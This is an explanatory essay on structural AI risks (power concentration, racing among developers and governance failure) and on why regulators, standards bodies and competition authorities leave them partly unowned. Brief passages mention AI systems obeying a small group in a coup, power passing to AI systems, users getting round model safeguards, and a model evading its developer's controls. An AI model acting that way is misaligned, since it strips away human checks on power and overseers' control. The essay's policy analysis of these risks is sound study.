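# Why structural AI risks fall between the mandates of security and standards institutions

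## What are structural AI risks, and which institutions deal with AI risk?

Structural AI risks arise from how artificial intelligence changes the incentives and power of many actors, such as companies, armies, governments and voters. They can arise without a faulty system or a criminal user. Three of these risks recur in writing on AI policy. Power concentration occurs when AI shifts economic, political or military power to a few people or organisations. Competitive dynamics are rivalries between developers or states that lead each of them to take risks it would avoid if the others did too. Governance failure occurs when rules and oversight bodies are too slow, weak, captured or divided to manage AI. The public bodies that work on AI risk mostly examine narrower questions, such as how a single model behaves, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the larger risks.

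### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which people use a working system unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person's wrongdoing or a machine's failure. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the setting in which people compete and make decisions, and how that setting affects what they do with the technology.

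Suppose an army has an AI system that finds missile launchers in satellite images. The system may mistake a convoy of lorries for launchers and raise a false alarm, which is an accident. An officer may use it to follow the buses of opposition protesters, which is misuse. Or it may work as designed and find every launcher that a rival state owns. The rival then has reason to fear that it could not strike back after an attack, which gives it a reason to fire first in a crisis. Nuclear war becomes more likely even if everyone involved is competent and defensively minded, which is a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe raise this danger to deterrence, though they add that its plausibility remains to be seen. Their historical parallel is the European railway system of 1914. The trains ran as planned, but on one prominent reading their interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing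 mobilisation. Historians still dispute how much the railways contributed to the war.

On this view, a risk is structural if different behavior by any one person or system would not have reduced the danger much. A more careful engineer can prevent many accidents, and stopping a criminal prevents misuse, but in the missile case, replacing any one general or fixing any one program changes little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

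Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later used the same test to define structural risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a harm is structural if it arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. They leave such risks out of their safety plan on the grounds that a developer can do little about them alone, since the risks "often require new norms or institutions". This is a fair reason for a company to give, but it leaves the problem to others.

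The vocabulary for structural AI risks is not settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. In finance, the term means the risk that one failure spreads through the whole system. In the EU's AI Act, it is a legal term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

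### Power concentration, competitive dynamics and governance failure

The most convenient definitions of the three risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled from published classifications. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. By the journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the count had reached 1,725 risks from 74 sources. The three risks are subdomains 6.1, 6.4 and 6.5, in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms. The repository has no "structural" heading, so calling them structural is an interpretation.

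Subdomain 6.1, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or can access powerful AI systems. Computing power is one measurable example. The AI research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data do not cover every chip. The figure is also a better measure of ownership than of control, because companies may rent their chips to others.

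AI can also concentrate political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a state has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that can do those people's work and that obey a small group would remove this obstacle. The coup itself would clearly be misuse, but the loss of a check on all potential plotters is a structural risk.

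Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without anyone planning it. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If taxes on AI profits come to pay for the state, that reason weakens, much as it does in oil states that can fund themselves without taxing the population. Elections may continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows" its own instructions, so they think aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They also distinguish between power ending up with a few people, which is power concentration as defined above, and power effectively passing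 to AI systems, which is not.

This forecast is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and a similar one, and points out that such accounts describe a gradual loss of human power while assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

Subdomain 6.4, "Competitive dynamics", has a more recent and better documented example. It covers developers or states that race to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set required safeguards for each level of model capability and committed the company to pause if it could not keep up. The new version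 dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor relayed one executive's reasoning that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

The statement clearly describes the mechanism, but it is weak evidence about motive, because a company that wanted to loosen its promises for other reasons might say the same. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input.

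Subdomain 6.5, "Governance failure", covers regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that do not keep pace with AI development and so cannot manage its risks. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited a lack of effective regulation alongside "heightened competition" in its own explanation, and Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework. Slattery and colleagues trace governance failure to three difficulties: courts and regulators struggle to establish who is liable when an AI system causes harm, legislation moves more slowly than the technology, and companies know far more about their systems than the officials supposed to influence them.

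Kulveit and colleagues give an example from the labour market. An employer who hires a person faces costs from minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, but few equivalent costs when giving the same work to an AI system. The current rules therefore favour AI systems, although nobody designed them to do so.

These risks reinforce one another. A race makes competing more expensive, which drives out smaller firms and leaves more power with those that remain. Large firms can use that power to lobby for weak rules, which leave the race unchecked. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one problem can create another. For example, if the state redistributes AI wealth to people who no longer earn wages, those people come to depend on the state just as it depends less on them. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, considers such feedback loops dangerous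 enough to count as their own class of structural risk.

The concentration of chips and the withdrawn pledge are facts, but the harms that might follow from them are still predictions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools AI agents use, judged the structural risks of such agents "mostly theoretical".

Researchers recognise these risks, though unevenly. In the repository's 2025 update, power centralization appeared in 41% of the source documents, governance failure in 30% and competitive dynamics in 21%, compared with 56% for AI systems' lack of capability or robustness. These figures measure how often the documents listed each risk, not how likely or severe it is.

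### Is "structural" a separate category?

Some researchers doubt it, and the standard example, an accident with a structural cause, shows why. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

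Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find structural causes behind the *Challenger* explosion, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI developers face the same dynamics. Misuse can also have structural causes. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, mention researchers who spread models because their careers reward publication, and others then use those models for misinformation. They conclude that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much incentives contributed to a given harm. Krueger goes further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* and regards most existential risk from AI as structural.

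One commenter in the discussion of Krueger's post worried that the word "structural" can suggest that nobody in particular was at fault, whereas people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. The worry is reasonable, since a company could blame its own negligence on market pressure.

Some structural risks fall outside this overlap. Clarke and Whittlestone list cases that need neither malice nor incompetence, including markets that become more monopolistic because AI favours large firms, and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. A body that investigates accidents can trace them to the incentives behind them, as the Uber investigators did, but it has no case to open when there is no accident and no culprit.

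### Security institutes and standards bodies

A security institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Staff at these institutes check, for instance, whether a model can break into computer networks or help somebody make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a determined user tries to get round them. Shah and colleagues describe the general method as developers practise it. Testers choose tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, decide in advance what score would be worrying, and see how the model does, which produces a finding about that one model.

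Standards bodies write agreed technical specifications so that different companies can build, test or manage something in the same way. ISO and IEC do this internationally, CEN and CENELEC for Europe, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where CAISI began, for the United States. Their AI documents describe how an organisation can identify and control the risks of the systems it makes or uses. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) names two early examples, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, both voluntary. A standard usually gains force when a law refers to it or a customer insists on it.

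### Duty, power and will

The mandate of a security or standards institution is the set of tasks and powers that a law, an order or a founding document gives it. This mandate determines what the institution may or must do. An institution can leave a risk alone because it lacks the duty, the power or the will to deal with it.

The staff of a security institute might learn that a developer has cut its safety testing from two months to one week because a rival is about to release a model. If the institute's founding document limits them to testing models for help with weapons and hacking, they lack a duty to act, and nobody can reproach them for ignoring the company's timetable. If the document requires them to watch for competitive pressure, but they cannot demand the company's records, order a delay or afford the specialists they need, they lack power. If they have the task, the authority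 and the money, and the director still does nothing, the institute lacks the will. The director may fear a minister who wants the company to win, or may want to avoid a quarrel with another agency that regards the matter as its own.

Power in this sense includes practical means as well as legal authority. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the biggest obstacle to structural measures within countries tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. They saw a deeper problem between countries, where no authority can impose rules on rival states. Regulators also lack power when they know less than the companies they regulate, a gap that Slattery and colleagues describe.

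Duty, power and will require different evidence. A founding document shows whether an institution has a duty, and its budget, staffing and rights to information show how much power it has to carry out that duty. Its will can be judged only by what it did when it could have acted. Will is the hardest to establish because officials who would rather not act have an incentive to claim they lack the power. Many mandates also permit a task without requiring it, in which case whether the institution acts depends on its will.

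The remedies also differ. A regulatory gap, in the strict sense, is a recognised harm that no authority has both the duty and the power to address. If an authority has both but does not act, the harm remains, and a legislature could rewrite its mandate without changing anything. Similarly, assigning a task by law achieves little if the body already has that task but no budget for it.

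## Are these risks really unowned?

The three risks are regulatory gaps only if no authority has both the duty and the power to address them. Besides security institutes and standards bodies, the candidates include competition authorities, which police large firms, courts, which enforce constitutions, and legislatures, which can take up almost any subject. This section first covers how often AI-specific laws and policies deal with these risks, then turns to those older authorities.

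### What AI laws and policies cover

The largest count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the AI Risk Repository, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's AGORA archive holds laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), a pilot published in October 2025, used a language model to sort more than 950 of these documents by the risks they address, using the repository's 24 subdomains. The researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, as CSET describes. The April 2026 update, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the work to more than 1,000 documents.

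The model scores every document on every subdomain from one to three. A one means the document does not mention the risk. A two means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A three, or "good coverage", means it sets out governance measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. According to a summary of *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team found this scale more reliable than the five-point one used in the pilot, and also rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

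Across the whole archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency as the most covered subdomains. Power centralization is among the five least covered, along with AI welfare, risks from interacting AI agents, the devaluation of human work and environmental harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026.

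| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 AI system security | 332 | 73 |
| 6.5 Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| 6.1 Power centralization | 21 | 1 |

About 3% of the federal documents mention power centralization, and only one covers it well. Researchers raise it far more often, in 41% of the classifications behind the AI Risk Repository. Competitive dynamics is the fourth most mentioned of the 24 subdomains, but five in six of those mentions are brief.

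The figure for governance failure is unreliable. Almost every AI law sets up some form of governance, such as an office, a review or a reporting duty. Under the scoring rules, a document should count only if it describes how such arrangements might fail, but the model tends to count documents that merely use the vocabulary of governance. On an earlier page, the *AI Governance Map*, researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative wrote that "we cannot use the conclusion" that this risk is among the most covered. The initiative gives a milder warning about the same bias on its current page and reports that a systematic validation study is still under way. The count for competitive dynamics may have a similar problem, since the model could confuse documents that urge the United States to win an AI race with documents that raise concerns about racing. The researchers have not reported that error, so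 this is only a suspicion.

Even accurate scores would not settle whether these risks are unowned. Most of the archive is American, federal and in English, so it shows little about Europe or China. It also mixes laws in force with bills that never passed. In the April update, 44% of the documents classed as binding law were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. Hung and colleagues gave a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

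The most important limit is that AGORA typically leaves out laws of general application. A merger statute that never mentions AI could stop one AI company from buying another, but it would not be counted under power centralization. The mapping is good evidence that people who write AI policy in Washington rarely treat concentrated power as an AI problem. It cannot show that nobody is responsible for it, as Hung and colleagues also note. They suggest that coverage is thin where harms are indirect or cumulative, where people disagree about values, or where responsibility is unclear. That is plausible, but their counts do not test it.

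### Laws compared with company frameworks

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post by Franklin (2026), is a smaller review that scores enforcement as well as coverage. It rates 21 prominent instruments on 29 kinds of risk. The instruments include the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework, an international declaration and several AI companies' safety frameworks. An instrument gets zero if it does not address a risk, one if it only mentions it, two if it contains specific provisions and three if penalties, audits or an oversight body back those provisions. The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control risks scored highest, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks scored lowest, at 0.30.

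On alignment and control, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 and the EU AI Act scored 1.3. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's framework scored zero. Franklin concludes that companies write strong provisions where safety helps them sell products and weak ones where the companies contribute to the problem, and that no company will make binding commitments about its own market concentration.

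The argument is sensible, but the scores support it only partly. In the category that includes regulatory capture and concentration among AI developers, Anthropic's policy scored 1.3 and DeepMind's 1.0, both above the average of 0.85. The scores also contradict Franklin's statement that no company framework earned a three on any risk, because an average of 2.3 requires at least one three. One person chose the instruments and devised the scale, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the broad pattern agrees with the MIT mapping. A high score for a voluntary policy also guarantees little, because the company can change the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

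Franklin adds that society is left relying partly on non-AI laws and institutions being flexible enough to handle these risks. The main objection to calling them unowned is that those laws and institutions may be able to cope.

### What competition authorities can reach

Governments have fought concentrated economic power for more than a century. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice can challenge mergers, sue monopolists that shut out rivals and act against competitors that collude. If these powers are enough to deal with concentration in AI, no new institution needs to take responsibility for it. *Antitrust and AI* (2025), the technology think tank ITIF's account of its congressional testimony, calls the existing framework "sufficiently well-founded and adaptable" and describes competition in models, cloud computing and chips as healthy.

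Competition authorities have looked at AI. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. The staff's concerns included the possibility that a developer could become locked in to the cloud company that funds it, but the report did not require any changes. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided that merger law did not apply, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI in the sense the law requires. A company can therefore have a great deal of influence over an AI developer without coming under merger law.

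Competition law is limited more fundamentally by its purpose. Competition officials ask whether a firm can raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals. They could find the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity acceptable if those companies compete hard. For someone worried about political power, five sets of executives would still be very few. A company that becomes dominant by making better products generally breaks no competition law. The law also doesn't cover a president or general who gains a loyal force of AI systems, because they are not market participants.

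### Constitutions, elections and legislatures

Constitutional and election law deal with political power directly. Constitutions divide authority among institutions and let courts strike down official acts that exceed it. Election law governs who votes, how officials count the votes and how candidates campaign. A leader who used AI to falsify a result or defy a court would be breaking existing rules, so part of the risk of power concentration clearly has an owner.

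These laws mainly bind governments, parties and candidates, and barely cover a company that buys most of the world's chips. They also need people to enforce them. A court order works because officials and police carry it out, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which AI systems replace many of those people. The coup would still be illegal, but fewer people could refuse to take part. The slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* may involve no illegal act. For example, courts would have nobody to try if a state came to depend on taxes from AI profits and listened less to its citizens.

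Legislatures have the widest power of any institution here. They could tax AI companies, break them up, pay for better oversight or limit how fast companies build. But they have no duty to use these powers, so a legislator who ignores racing between AI companies may lose votes but breaches no mandate. Legislatures are also slow. Several of the enacted documents that Hung and colleagues studied took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days.

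When lawmakers take up AI, interested parties often offer them a narrow definition of the danger. Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Neither a reckless race nor a dangerous concentration of power would be grounds for blocking a model. One company's draft is weak evidence of what Congress will do, but it shows how a bill about "frontier AI safety" can leave out structural risks.

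### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competition authorities do have both a duty and the power to oversee competitive dynamics between companies, but their duty is to keep companies competing, which is a problem when competition is the source of the risk.

Suppose four AI developers each want three more months to test their next model, but each fears that the others will not wait. The obvious remedy for safety is for all four to agree to wait, but under competition law that is an agreement among rivals to hold back a product that customers want. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal in themselves ("per se") and judge the rest under a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

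Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that a joint limit on releases could look like a restriction of output, and so might be illegal per se. It adds that public safety arguments fare poorly even under the rule of reason. Its authors had a stake in the question because they had developed a legislative proposal on it and advised the sponsors of a bill.

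They offer evidence that the law changes behaviour. One of their examples is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation by Chinese companies, and had not discussed how to counter it. All the members would gain from stopping distillation, so a lack of common interest is a poor explanation for their caution.

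How much antitrust law forbids is disputed. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, published the argument that the perceived risk of enforcement can be enough to deter cautious companies. Both may be right, since a company's lawyers can advise against a meeting that a court would have allowed.

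US antitrust agencies have added to the uncertainty. In late 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained that they offered no replacement. The agencies later opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and several groups asked them to cover AI safety, but by August 2026 they had issued no guidance on the subject. They had issued similar guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, stating that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, partly because such a statement does not bind private plaintiffs, and in 2015 Congress wrote the protection into law.

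On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development and written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company did not intend to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on the executives' own public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as potential harm to paying subscribers from slower development, which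 a safety advocate might see as the purpose of such an agreement.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their claims have not been proven, and the companies may never have made a definite agreement, let alone an enforceable one. Still, the case gives company lawyers a reason for caution.

#### The proposed exemption

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would settle part of the question. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information, and agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they did so only to reduce one of six security risks. In brief, the six are theft or weaponisation by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight,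 AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers, and unauthorised access. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before any joint delay and, if sued, prove their good faith. Price-fixing and market-sharing would stay illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office.

The bill would let companies legally agree to slow down in some cases, but its list of covered risks does not include racing itself. Developers could agree to delay a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but the exemption would not cover a delay made because governments needed time to catch up or because the pace of development was concentrating too much power in too few hands.

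The bill could even make power concentration harder to challenge. If the companies proved they had acted only for a covered purpose, the attorney general could stop a joint delay only by showing it was likely to increase the covered security risks overall. Evidence that the delay had entrenched the leading developers would not be enough unless it also cast doubt on the companies' motives. The notices to the Department of Justice would be exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders might never learn of the arrangement.

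Supporters expect the bill to test whether antitrust law was really what kept companies from coordinating. In a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Just Security also concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may keep the companies from working together. An exemption would remove a legal barrier but would not require anyone to slow down.

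Congress has not settled the matter. AIP's legislative tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, listed only the bill's introduction in July. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. A separate bipartisan draft would extend the 2015 law through fiscal 2035, according to ArcaMax, but that law protects the sharing of cyber threat information and does not cover an agreed pause.

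The competition authorities are suspicious of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the other side of American politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

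Their suspicion has some basis. If a pause came with rules that only the leading companies could afford to follow, it would protect them from smaller competitors, who could otherwise use the pause to catch up. An FTC official who refuses an exemption for this reason is guarding against concentrated power but may also be prolonging the race. As late as November 2026, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were debating whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

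### Who owns each risk

Power concentration is **partly owned**. Competition authorities can act against mergers and the abuse of market power, and courts can act against officials who seize power unlawfully. Neither is responsible for monitoring the lawful build-up of AI capacity by a few companies or governments, or for assessing how it affects a society's other checks on power. Federal AI documents barely mention power concentration, and this omission matters most for the lawful build-up, because general law does not cover it either.

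The risk from competitive dynamics is **owned for another purpose** when the rivals are companies. Competition authorities have ample power over agreements between AI developers, but their duty is to promote competition, so they are doing their job when they object to a joint slowdown. When the rivals are states, the risk is unowned because no competition authority or legislature has jurisdiction over both.

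Governance failure is **unowned** in the strict sense, although this grade is the least certain of the three because the best available count is unreliable. Legislatures have the power, but no duty, to repair weak or outdated oversight. Government auditors may have a duty to report that an agency is failing, and they sometimes point out gaps in the law, but they cannot close those gaps.

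## Why do regulators leave shared problems alone?

In *The Regulatory Commons* (2003), the American law professor William Buzbee argued that a problem with several possible regulators often gets less attention than a problem with only one. Concentrated power is a problem with several possible regulators. Other researchers attribute neglect to officials protecting their agency's territory and reputation, or to legislators giving one agency many goals. A rival school of economists expects little neglect, because it thinks agencies take all the territory they can get.

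### The regulatory commons

The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture ruin it because each gets all the benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. Buzbee studies the officials who could have limited the herd, while most writers on the tragedy study the pasture and the herders. The officials share an opportunity to regulate and tend to leave it unused.

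Regulators leave a shared problem alone when many of them could plausibly act on it, their jurisdictions do not match its causes and effects, and none of them has primacy, meaning that none is the obvious one to act first.

Urban sprawl, one of Buzbee's examples, meets all three. In the United States, a town council decides what people may build within its borders. The state transport department plans roads, federal officials help pay for highways and set air quality standards, and Congress subsidises home ownership through the tax code. All of them influence how far a city spreads. But a housing estate in one town puts cars on the roads of the next town, whose council had no say. If the first council refuses the estate, the developer may build it a few miles away, and the council will have lost the tax revenue without reducing the traffic.

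Buzbee's explanation for the neglect that follows has four parts:

- **Weak blame.** A commuter stuck in traffic could blame the council, the state, Congress or the developer. Each can point to the others with some justice, so no official expects to pay much of a price for leaving things as they are.
- **Diluted credit.** If the council acts and traffic improves, voters may thank the state for its new bus line. The council also cannot control the other regulators, whose decisions may undo its work.
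- **Information costs.** Residents have to find out which body can do what before they can ask for anything. Some petition the council and others write to Congress, so each official hears from only a few people and concludes that the problem is not pressing.
- **The pull of the status quo.** People tend to treat existing arrangements as the baseline and to resent losses more than they value gains of the same size. An official who changes the rules therefore has to face angry losers, while the people who would benefit are scattered and may not notice.

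This explanation holds even if officials are diligent and honest. Each may think sprawl is a serious problem and still reasonably decide to spend the year on something else.

To illustrate his theory, Buzbee chose problems that regulators had neglected. His examples are therefore weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because they cannot show how often regulators deal promptly with a shared problem. Later scholars have found further cases. Wiseman, for example, treats sites for renewable energy as a regulatory commons.

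One of these later cases does not fit the theory neatly, because some local regulators were willing to act. Foster and Swiney (2021), in *A Biotechnology “Regulatory Commons” Problem*, describe three counties in Hawai'i that passed ordinances on the environmental and health risks of genetically engineered seed crops, although state and federal authorities also had jurisdiction. Federal courts struck down the ordinances, holding that state law had implicitly displaced them. Foster and Swiney think the courts were wrong, partly because state and federal regulation also had significant gaps. A gap can therefore persist even when a regulator tries to fill it, because courts can block the attempt.

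### A small model of the choice to act

A simple formula makes the logic more exact. It is an illustration and does not come from Buzbee. Suppose an agency's gain from acting on a problem is

B/n − c − qL

where B is the total credit for dealing with the problem, n is the number of agencies that could claim some of it, c is the cost of acting, q is the chance of failure and L is the blame for failing. The agency acts if the result is above zero. The table uses invented numbers, with L set at 50 throughout.

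| Situation | B | n | c | q | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sole owner | 100 | 1 | 30 | 0.2 | 60 |
| One of five possible regulators | 100 | 5 | 30 | 0.5 | −35 |
| One of five, with all its costs paid | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| One agency gets all the credit, but the others can still interfere | 100 | 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 45 |
| One of five, after a crisis | 300 | 5 | 30 | 0.5 | 5 |

A regulator that shares a problem with four others is more likely to fail because the others control some of the causes. The gain falls by 95 between the first two rows, with 80 coming from splitting the credit and 15 from the greater risk of failure. With these numbers, paying all of the agency's costs would not make it act, but making it the clear owner would, even if it remained as likely to fail. Other numbers could reverse that result, so the table shows only that a larger budget and clearer responsibility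 are different remedies.

The formula leaves out blame for doing nothing, which Buzbee considers very important. Suppose the public would assign 40 units of blame for inaction. An agency solely responsible for the problem would bear all 40, which gives it another reason to act. If five agencies split the blame equally, each would bear eight. Acting would still cost each of them 35, so all five would still prefer to do nothing.

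The formula also assumes that agencies share the credit equally, whoever did the work. If the first agency to act could keep all the credit, each of the five would expect to gain 45 and would hurry to act first. Much of the disagreement between Buzbee and the economists who expect agencies to expand is about this assumption.

### Turf and autonomy

An agency's turf is the set of tasks that its officials regard as their own and defend against rivals. The economist Anthony Downs gave an early account of turf in his 1960s book *Inside Bureaucracy*, where he pictured policy as a territory. Each bureau has a heartland where it alone decides, surrounded by border zones where it shares influence with others. A no man's land lies between the bureaus, where several have some influence and none dominates. A regulatory commons looks much like this no man's land, but Downs focused more on border disputes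 than on the possibility that every bureau would stay away.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads usually care more about autonomy than about size, which gives them a reason to avoid shared problems. They want a distinct job, few rivals and freedom to do the work in their own way. They may not welcome a new task, even one that brings money and staff, if it also brings competitors, critics or a kind of work the agency does badly.

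Some of Wilson's examples, recounted in a reader's review on Goodreads, suggest that agencies do not always want to grow. J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving head of the FBI, was hardly shy of power, but he refused to take on drug enforcement and organised crime because he feared that the work could corrupt his agents or distract them. In 1947 the US Army's leaders gave up a large part of their organisation by helping to create a separate air force, so that the army's own flying branch would not swamp it.

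### Reputation and cooperation between agencies

Busuioc (2016), in *Friend or Foe*, uses reputation to explain when officials will work with another agency and when they will resist. She argues that an agency survives politically if its audiences, such as ministers, voters and professional peers, believe that it does something useful that no other body does. She therefore expects officials to welcome cooperation that helps them do their core job and leaves their special role intact, and to resist cooperation that could turn a partner into a rival. She also expects them to avoid joint work that has little to do with their core job, especially if it is complicated or likely to attract attention, because the credit would be small and a failure would be visible.

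Addressing AI's effect on the distribution of power lies outside the core work of most existing regulators. They would find it hard to show success, and their mistakes would be public.

To test the theory, Busuioc compared two European Union agencies. Europol collects and analyses intelligence on serious crime from national police forces. Frontex organises joint operations at the EU's external borders with guards and equipment that member states supply. Both depend on national authorities that are sensitive about sovereignty. National representatives dominate both management boards, and neither agency can compel a national authority to help, even where the law uses the word "shall" for that authority's duty.

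Border services cooperated with Frontex across the whole range of its work, while police forces were reluctant to share information with Europol, even though on paper the two agencies should have met similar resistance. According to a 2008 House of Lords report cited by Busuioc, up to 80% of the bilateral exchanges between national liaison offices took place outside Europol's formal systems.

Busuioc attributes the difference to how each kind of official earns a good reputation. Police forces earn theirs by making arrests and closing cases at home. If a detective passes names and telephone numbers to Europol, Europol may be the one to announce the arrest. One interviewee said the hero in law enforcement is "the guy who solves the case". Others described a fear that Europol would find leads in several more countries and make a simple investigation difficult. In the formula, sharing would lower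 the detective's part of B and raise both c and q.

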